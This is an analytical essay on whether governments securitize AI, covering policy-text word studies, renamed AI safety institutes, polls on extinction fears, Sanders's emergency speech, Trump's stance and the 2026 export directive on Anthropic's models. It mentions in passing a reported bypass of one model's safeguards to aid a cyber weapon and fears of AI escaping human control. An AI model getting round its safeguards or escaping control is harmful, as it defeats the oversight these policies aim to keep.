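The percentages also do not separate a text's subject from its author's claims. The highest share of militarization that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report is 43.7%, in a 2020 Congressional Research Service paper on AI and national security. The service explains issues to members of Congress and does not recommend policies. Its analysts were not making a securitizing move when they discussed weapons and rivals, because their subject required it.

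Relative to how common each code was, regulation occurred with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat". Militarization occurred with the two about equally, so the word "threat" is a poor sign of military thinking. "Adversary" is a much better one, since it occurred with militarization 18 times and with regulation only once. Catastrophe occurred with control 41 times and with regulation 19 times, but never with militarization, so these texts largely discuss catastrophe and military uses separately.

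Some of the classifications depend on judgment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based because it refers to extinction, conveys urgency and compares AI to nuclear war, although its signatories requested no exceptional measure. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, also warned of existential danger to humanity, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class them as risk-based because they included proposals for research and international governance. The extinction statement may have been classed as threat-based only because it is one sentence long, which left no room for proposals.

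The percentages also don't show what legal power a government used. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this as normal politics, since aircraft makers and drug companies face similar duties. That describes the duty fairly, but the order, which used the vocabulary of risk management, imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a law that Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War.

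### Three meanings of "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. Instead of labeling passages by hand, they used software to map which words appear near each other. A window of 15 words moved along each text, and the software linked two words if they shared a window more often than chance would predict. It measured the strength of each link with a formula called normalized pointwise mutual information:

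NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the proportion of windows containing the word x, and P(x, y) is the proportion containing both x and y. The score is 0 if x and y appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

Guo and Zhang then used three measures to find the most important words in each network. Degree centrality is the share of the other words that a word is linked to. In the American network, for example, "risk" was linked to 19 of the 49 other words. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words. Betweenness measures how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others, so words that connect separate parts of a network score highly.

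In the European texts, "high risk" had the most links to other terms. The terms with the highest eigenvector scores included "conformity assessment", the check that a product must pass before sale, and "notified body", an outside organization that carries out such checks. "Conformity assessment" also had the highest betweenness of any European term. The closest neighbor of "safety" was "health", and the two appeared together in 715 text windows. These results strongly support Guo and Zhang's conclusion that the EU governs AI as a product that somebody must certify.

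In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability", and areas of use such as education, employment and finance had the highest eigenvector scores. Guo and Zhang infer that American officials treat AI as a system that needs to perform well, with each sector managing its own risks.

Their own counts give this conclusion little support. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appeared in only 15 windows. As a 15-word window moves through a text one word at a time, it captures a single occurrence of a word 15 times, so each word probably occurs just once in the whole American collection. The formula gives a high score to a rare word whose single appearance happens to be near "safety". In the European texts, "robustness" shared 141 windows with "safety", ten times as many as in the American texts. "Finance" is also rare, occurring six times. It may score highly because officials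 list it together with education, employment and other sectors, and words in a recurring list raise one another's scores.

In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbor of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". "Stability" shared 128 of its 135 windows with *anquan*, so the association rests on more than a single sentence. The terms with the highest eigenvector scores concerned AI-generated content and how to label it. Guo and Zhang conclude that Chinese officials treat AI as part of the infrastructure of society and try to keep its output from disturbing public order. They also claim that *anquan* connects the technical vocabulary with the political one, but its betweenness is only 0.05, compared with 0.30 for "R&D" and 0.29 for "algorithm". A language with one word for safety and security will also make the two look fused whatever the policy is. German has one word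 too, *Sicherheit*, so the German version of the EU's AI Act could give the same impression.

Guo and Zhang argue from these differences that the three governments use the same words while governing different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". The argument is a useful warning to negotiators, because a joint declaration on "AI safety" may commit one government to certifying products and another to controlling what chatbots say about politics. But Guo and Zhang also claim that the differences make coordination practically impossible, which their networks cannot show. Testing was among the closest neighbors of *anquan*, and the European conformity assessment is a kind of testing, so officials could start by comparing test methods even if their wider aims differ.

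Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have already securitized AI. But the most prominent terms in their networks are everyday administrative ones, such as certificates, filings and labels, which do not show securitization even if the assumption is right.

### Security behind ordinary regulation

Earlier work on China suggests that analysts should examine how governments use security language as well as the vocabulary itself. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter in order to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about China's technology, the regime's own security needs and competition with other great powers all encouraged this. In this case, the government used the security claim more to recruit effort and investment than to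 win permission to break rules. Zeng warned that securitization could backfire by turning China inward and harming the industry it was meant to strengthen.

According to *ChatGPT as a security threat*, the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders fear losing both the technological competition and control over ideology. The government then introduced measures to regulate generative AI. A company that registers a model or labels its output may therefore be following a routine procedure that officials designed to protect a regime whose survival they consider at stake.

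Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, found that security concerns entered European regulation by a different route. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 mainly as a market law and deliberately left out military uses. But police forces wanted exceptions to the proposed ban on facial recognition in public places, and some American strategists wanted Europe to give up its separate approach and join an alliance against China. Mügge called this trend "more security in regulation". He observed that AI is especially prone to it because hospitals, police forces and armies can use the same technique, which tempts officials to treat doubtful cases as security matters.

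Mügge used "securitization" loosely, to mean putting security ahead of considerations such as privacy or economic gain. By that definition, a government can securitize a technology without claiming that anyone's survival is in danger. His evidence does not show that Europeans had accepted AI as an existential threat, and he described the struggle as undecided.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It also lets police use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These exceptions take up a small part of a very long law, so they would barely show up in a word count, even though a single clause excludes all purely military AI from the law's protections.

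### The renamed safety institutes

Counting words in official texts can reveal securitizing moves and the kind of language officials use to make them. It cannot show whether an audience accepted a move or what measures followed. In the study of Dutch climate policy, the researchers addressed this problem by recording which organizations and policy instruments each document favored, as well as its vocabulary, and by interviewing seven policymakers and experts to find out whether practice matched the documents.

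One can also examine what happens when a government changes its words. In 2025, Britain and the United States both renamed the institutes they had founded in 2023 to test advanced AI models.

In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team to study criminal misuse together with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

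Much of the institute's work stayed the same after the name change. It had tested models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities since its early days, and it continued to study whether people could keep control of advanced systems. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million research program on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, which is central to what researchers had called AI safety. The institute brought in the police and ended some work on fairness when it was renamed, but it did not become a defense agency.

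The American government also dropped the word "safety", but did not replace it with "security". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he still told the center to test models for dangers to national security, particularly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had been doing this too, and in November 2024 it had set up a task force for such testing with the Defense Department and other agencies.

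The clearest change was Lutnick's instruction that the center assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden ways an adversary could exploit them. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's counts, talk of an adversary was the best sign of military thinking, so these steps look like a move toward threat-based securitization. But DeepSeek had become famous only that January, and the institute might well have tested its models under its old name too.

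The new names of the British and American AI institutes reflected different political messages. Britain wanted to show that it took security seriously, and the United States that it was freeing American companies from regulation. In practice, both institutes kept testing for many of the same dangers, developers continued to take part voluntarily, and neither renaming gave officials the power to stop a company from releasing a model. The names alone therefore do not show that Britain securitized AI in 2025 or that the United States did the reverse. They are better evidence of each government's political message than of how exceptional the treatment of AI had become.

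### Whether risk regulation is securitization

Scholars disagree about whether managing risk is a form of securitization. Corry says it is not. He argues that stretching the theory to cover every precaution would blur its central idea, and that risk politics has its own advantages and dangers. The Dutch study follows another school, which treats threat language and risk language as stronger and weaker degrees of securitization. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) likewise places risk management on a scale between normal policymaking and emergency treatment.

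Corry's view fits most AI regulation better. A legislature that weighs the costs, requires companies to test their models and leaves disputes to the courts is acting within the rules of normal politics, even if its members were worried about a catastrophe. If such a law counted as securitization, so would rules on aircraft maintenance. A testing law can even be a step toward desecuritization, because it gives officials a routine way to deal with a danger they might otherwise present as an emergency.

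An issue can avoid emergency treatment and still get little public debate. Barquet and colleagues studied how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepared for climate change. The cities used different methods, but in all of them the language of risk made the subject less political, because experts dealt with it through models and monitoring while larger questions about society received little attention. Wæver wanted "less security, more politics", but this kind of risk management can reduce politics as well as security.

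How much risk to accept is the political question about AI that experts are most likely to settle out of public view. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the methods for analyzing nuclear risk. He suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also insisted that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much to accept.

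Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has made this decision for AI, and that companies and AI safety organizations have set their own standards instead. In their view, these groups cite an arms race and existential danger to justify lower safety standards for military AI than engineers would accept elsewhere. Khlaaf and Myers West overstate the case when they suggest that technologists alone set the limits, since elected legislators decided which uses of AI the EU would ban or treat as high-risk. But the AI Act exempts military systems, their main concern, so their criticism still applies to those systems.

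The term "risk-based securitization" is best kept for precautions that take priority over other goods without the usual trade-offs, or that escape the usual review. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think, for example, that a duty to report on the largest models fits within normal politics, but that a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability. Officials could justify either scheme in the same language of risk. The schemes would differ in how many people and companies had to comply, and in whether those affected could challenge the rules in court or vote for a legislature that would repeal them.

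## Who has to accept the claim

Officials can call AI a threat for years without changing how anyone governs it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made securitization depend on an audience's acceptance, but they described that audience only loosely, as the people the securitizing actor tries to convince to accept exceptional procedures. That could mean voters, judges or a handful of ministers. Wæver later admitted that the term needed a better definition and probably had to cover several kinds of audience.

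The gap matters for AI because the possible audiences disagree. In September 2026, almost three quarters of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The same month, President Trump called such fears a "hoax", and a bill to ban superintelligence went to a Senate committee and did not advance.

### Moral and formal support

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq distinguishes two kinds of support. An audience gives moral support when it agrees that the danger is real and the response justified. It gives formal support when it authorizes the response, for example by a vote in parliament. Balzacq uses the term "enabling audience" for the body whose authorization a government needs.

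*‘Securitization’ revisited*, by Balzacq and two colleagues, uses Paul Roe's study of the Iraq war to illustrate the difference between formal and moral support. Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion in 2003, but Parliament voted for the invasion and British troops took part. Formal support was enough to start the war without moral support. Public worry about AI is the reverse case, since it authorizes nothing until a legislature or an executive acts on it.

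Mark Salter, another security scholar, adds that securitizing actors speak in popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, and that each setting has its own rules. A senator who tells a rally that AI could wipe out humanity needs a vivid story and the crowd's trust. Party leaders would ask the senator how many votes a ban would win and which donors it would anger. Officials who write testing rules would need to know which models the rules cover and how to measure the danger. Researchers at a machine-learning conference would ask about probability and evidence.

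Salter's scheme does not explain how acceptance in one setting leads to action in another. Léonard and Kaunert tried to fill this gap with a model by John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the American government's agenda. In Kingdon's model, policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political moment coincide. For instance, scientists may convince the public that AI is dangerous, but no law follows until somebody has drafted a bill and an election has produced a majority willing to pass it.

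Researchers have no settled test for whether an audience has accepted a claim. In a study of trafficking in post-Soviet Central Asia, Jackson suggested treating a change in policy as a sign of acceptance. But governments change policies gradually and for many reasons, and a legislature might restrict AI to protect jobs without believing that anyone's survival is at stake. Opinion polls are also an imperfect test, because they usually record what people fear and seldom what they would allow a government to do about it.

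### Worry in opinion polls

The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". The second question describes a weaker threat, so the two results do not show that worry rose by 27 points.

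Questions about likelihood produce lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico from September 13 to 15, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Russia's state news agency, reports that only 17% thought it almost certain.

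The worry has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals are now concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Few voters treat the danger as their most pressing problem. In Jain's poll, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still did not list it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The poll preceded the prominent warnings of September, so the proportion may have changed. But an existential threat is supposed to come before everything else, and people who rank it below other issues have not accepted it in the sense the theory requires. They may doubt their own answer or, as with nuclear war, think the danger is remote and beyond their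 influence.

The measures that most people support belong to normal politics. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Asked what American companies should do, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, conducted from September 24 to 28 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A legislature could adopt any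 of these policies after open debate. None of the questions concerned secret orders, the seizure of a laboratory or a ban on appeals to the courts, so the answers cannot show that the public consents to those measures.

Voters also acted on AI directly in the November midterms, when they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. This was formal support, but only for local limits on construction, and it is hard to know how many voters were thinking about extinction and how many about noise or electricity prices.

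Americans also have little trust in the people who would use exceptional powers. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who are worried about AI but distrust everyone in charge have good reason to prefer independent standards to emergency powers. A sudden disaster could raise trust in leaders, as in September 2001, when approval of George W. Bush jumped from about half of Americans to almost 90%. Polls taken in calmer times are therefore weak evidence of what people would accept in a crisis.

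### Framing experiments

Polls cannot show whether warnings of extinction cause the worry or merely accompany it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already does to society, or emphasized its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present problems such as biased algorithms, as many critics of the warnings believe.

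In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, with no sign that they became less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophic risks across the experiments. Securitizing actors can therefore win some moral support with a headline without having to draw attention away from other problems.

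However, a participant can express great concern about both kinds of danger without giving anything up, while a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Britain's testing institute fits that argument, since it gave up its focus on bias when it became the AI Security Institute in 2025. A security claim about AI can therefore draw officials' attention away from present harms even if it does not distract the public from them.

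The experiments also measured concern rather than willingness to suspend ordinary rules. Someone who becomes more worried after reading a headline may want a stronger regulator, a treaty or no action at all.

### Scientists and officials

The scientific audience has not settled on one danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method that usually collects expert judgments over several rounds, with 272 experts from around the world. Each expert chose the three of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the leading one got only about twice that share.

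The five-year period probably lowered the number of experts who chose extinction, because an expert who expects a catastrophe in the 2030s would have had reason to choose something else. But the result does not suit a securitizing actor who wants to cite science in support of emergency rule, because almost as many experts chose the centralization of power as chose weapons, and emergency rule also centralizes power.

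The officials who test AI models at the British and American institutes have accepted the narrower claim that frontier models might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. So far they have treated the danger as a matter for routine assessment.

### Sanders's "national emergency"

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". He warned of "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and threaten humanity's existence, and said that he was no expert but listened to experts. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported beforehand that Sanders would cite Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several leaders of AI companies. He was using the authority of scientists to persuade politicians, who are Salter's elite audience.

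Sanders's speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Austin used the term "misfire" for a performative that fails because the speaker lacks the authority, as when a wedding guest pronounces the couple married. But Sanders may not have intended a performative, since the words "in my view" mark his sentence as an opinion.

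The bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would pause the development of advanced AI, ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, explains that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and objects that this would cover AI that already exists. Casar told the magazine's readers more about a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, than about a total one, and called the narrower ban a priority for the next Congress.

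Sanders's speech contains most elements of a securitizing move. He named a threat to humanity's survival and demanded urgent action. But he wanted a statute, which both chambers would have to pass, the president could veto, and people could challenge in court. Sanders also compared AI companies to toy makers and restaurants, whose products the authorities can already investigate or withdraw. He argued that AI has escaped the ordinary rules, and he wanted Congress to apply them.

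His other statements support this reading. In his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he complained that AI gets "far too little discussion in Congress", the media and the general population. His Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents a halt to building data centers as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders uses the danger to ask for more time to debate, not to cut debate short. In December he conceded that the experts' fears might be "misplaced", and said that he "would rather be safe than sorry". This is an argument for precaution, which opponents can answer by questioning the odds or the cost.

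The speech may not be ordinary politics. Basaran, whose work Balzacq and his colleagues discuss, found that states often create exceptional policies through ordinary laws. Her example is the airport waiting zone. A law that let an agency close any laboratory without a hearing would be extraordinary even if Congress passed it by a large majority, so the content of the Sanders bill matters as well as the procedure.

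The word "emergency" could also have effects that Sanders does not want. Once a claim has gained enough acceptance to justify emergency measures, people other than the original speaker can use it. A future president could cite years of warnings from senators while invoking powers that Sanders never requested. Politicians therefore have good reason to be careful with the word. Still, Sanders asked for a law rather than emergency powers, and his speech is best understood as normal politics expressed in emergency language.

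### Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

Because only the president can declare a national emergency, Trump is an enabling audience for much of what a securitizing actor might want. At first he rejected the claim about humanity outright. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*. Wæver would not have counted this as desecuritization, because calling a danger a hoax suggests there is nothing to debate.

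Trump softened his language over the next two months. In October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

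These statements show that Trump came to accept AI as a policy problem, but not that he accepted it as a threat to humanity's survival. His condition about China suggests that his referent object was the nation. He had already used the same rivalry as a reason not to slow down, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press noted in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Their article also reported 67% disapproval of his record on AI, so pressure from voters may explain the softer tone, though his officials or the industry could also have persuaded him.

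In November, major outages disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Sanders said such incidents might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care and other essential services. According to Giella, Trump said he was not worried, and his administration maintained that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Trump could have used the outages as a reason to claim emergency powers over AI, but he declined to.

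### Humanity or the nation

The claim that America must not lose to China has weaker public support than the claim that AI could endanger everyone. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. In Politico's poll, according to Sputnik, 43% would accept the country falling behind if that made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. Respondents favored a pause in developing more advanced systems by 48% to 31%. The split over falling behind is close enough that a prominent Chinese breakthrough could reverse it.

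American officials also have to persuade foreign audiences. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, considers their claim that Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. European companies and governments may accept it, or they may give more weight to their own good experience with the equipment and their interest in continuing to trade. Washington can restrict what Americans buy, but it has no formal authority abroad, so it needs governments with different interests to accept its security claims.

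The public has accepted that AI may endanger humanity, but it does not treat the danger as its top priority and has not agreed to extraordinary measures. Trump has accepted the claim about the nation much more fully than the claim about humanity. Congress had given the claim about humanity no formal support by early December, but that may soon change. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, so from January they will control which bills get a vote, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his that month. If they pass it, Trump can still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

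## Which government measures on AI count as extraordinary

Between June and November 2026, the executive branch acted on AI without waiting for the public or Congress to authorize extraordinary measures. Officials set up secret tests for frontier models, forced one company to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days, and restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. The administration presented most of this as voluntary, while critics described it as a licensing system that Congress had never approved. Judging between these accounts requires criteria for distinguishing extraordinary measures from ordinary but unpopular ones.

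### Four questions

Normal politics in a democracy requires officials to act under laws that legislators make, in public view and subject to the courts. Each requirement suggests a question about a new measure:

1. Does it lack a clear basis in ordinary law? Officials should be able to name a statute that plainly covers what they are doing. A power that exists only during an emergency does not count as ordinary law.
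2. Does it bypass the legislature? An agency may fill in the details of a statute. It bypasses Congress if it takes a power that Congress has considered and not granted, or skips steps that Congress prescribed.
3. Does it rest on secrecy? People who must follow a rule should be able to read it and learn the reasons for it.
4. Does it escape review? Anyone the measure harms should be able to ask a court or another independent body to overturn it while that would still help.

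The answers are matters of degree, and some count more than others. Secrecy alone is weak evidence that a measure is extraordinary, since tax inspectors and bank examiners also keep their findings confidential. A lack of review can be enough by itself, even if Congress granted the power by statute. If the answers are only partly yes, it takes several of them to justify the label. The test also does not show whether a measure is wise, because a government can break its own rules for good reasons or make a serious mistake while following them.

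### Security as routine

The Paris School, a group of scholars whose best-known members are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, doubts that one can recognize security politics by the rules it breaks, as these questions assume. In *Security and Immigration* (2002), Bigo argued that migration became a security issue less through speeches than through the daily work of police, customs officers, intelligence analysts and private firms, who share databases, draw up profiles and compete for budgets. *What's in an act?* (Huysmans, 2011) describes "little security nothings", such as programming an algorithm or watching camera footage. None of these is a decisive act, but together they can change how a country is governed. In the case of AI, a visa officer who starts asking Chinese machine-learning students for extra documents breaks no rule and makes no speech, yet treats them as a danger.

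The answer to all four questions is no for Dutch sea defenses, which show that a country can protect its survival entirely through routine measures. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. The Dutch parliament sets safety standards for the dikes by statute, and regional water boards, which hold elections and raise their own taxes, maintain most of them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed that saying "dikes" in the Netherlands already implies priority, much as "defense" does elsewhere, so nobody has to argue for it again.

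The Gulf monarchies, which Seloom studied in 2025, are a harder case for the test. In Saudi Arabia the king legislates by decree, advised by an appointed council. If he ordered facial recognition on every street, he would be acting under ordinary law, with no elected legislature to bypass. He would probably be no more secretive than usual, and his subjects would be unable to overturn the order in court, as with his earlier decrees. Under the test, the order would not count as extraordinary, even though the police would be watching people far more closely than before.

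The test is therefore a poor guide to how oppressive a country's ordinary rules are. It works better for the United States, where Congress and the courts can be bypassed. The Paris School still offers a useful correction, which is that officials seldom need a new power when they can stretch a routine one. An analyst should therefore ask which tool they used and what they had used it for before.

The table applies the four questions to the American measures of 2026. The reasons follow.

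| Measure | Unclear legal basis? | Bypasses Congress? | Secret? | Escapes review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on access to frontier models, June 2 | No, while voluntary | No | Partly | Little to review |
| Directive on Mythos and Fable, June 12 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Largely |
| Unpublished framework, August | Yes, if companies cannot refuse | Yes, if companies cannot refuse | Yes | Yes |
| White House Accord, September 29, and Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | No, while voluntary | No | Depends on the Force | Little to review |
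| Rule on remote access to chips, November 19 | Mostly no | Partly | No | Largely |

### The June order on voluntary access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government would also help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Trump cited no particular statute and specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

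The administration argues that the country needs both strong defenses and a fast-moving industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that early access to a model could let agencies find dangerous uses before its public release. It also notes that developers can decline, that the review may be too short, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

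Critics objected to the discretion the order gives officials. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the order's rejection of licensing but was wary of officials selecting trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump did not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners' privileged access could last, so a model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few companies. Leading developers might welcome this because they, unlike their smaller competitors, would help write the rules.

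As written, the order is normal politics, although it has a classified component. A president may direct agencies and invite companies to cooperate, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a Commerce Department agency access to new models before release. A company could have declined without breaking the law. Trump justified the order by citing the danger of cyberattacks and the value of American leadership, but he did not claim that the nation's survival was at stake.

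### The directive on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a license before exporting or transferring its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

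Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the Anthropic order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a license because its product might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials use these "is informed" letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the letters have restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

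Lutnick stretched this tool in two ways. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, Canadians included. Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export, although someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

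The government could argue in two ways that access to a model transfers controlled technology. First, foreign laboratories can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation, so access may give away much of the technology. Second, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that answers useful for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain", so on either assessment the government lacks a clear basis in ordinary law.

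Congress had been considering the same power. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and the bill was still pending in June. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it.

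The department did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive was also hard to challenge in court, because Congress had exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to sue agencies. Customers could still argue that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory authority, and Legion LegalTech, a firm with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on June 23. Its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that it dropped the case after access returned, so the lawsuit never tested the government's theory.

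The administration said it had acted as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives agreed that officials had overstated the threat.

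Another possible motive emerged later. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. If the report is right, the case for foreign restrictions was stronger than the dispute over safeguards suggested, but the government's secrecy prevented outsiders from checking.

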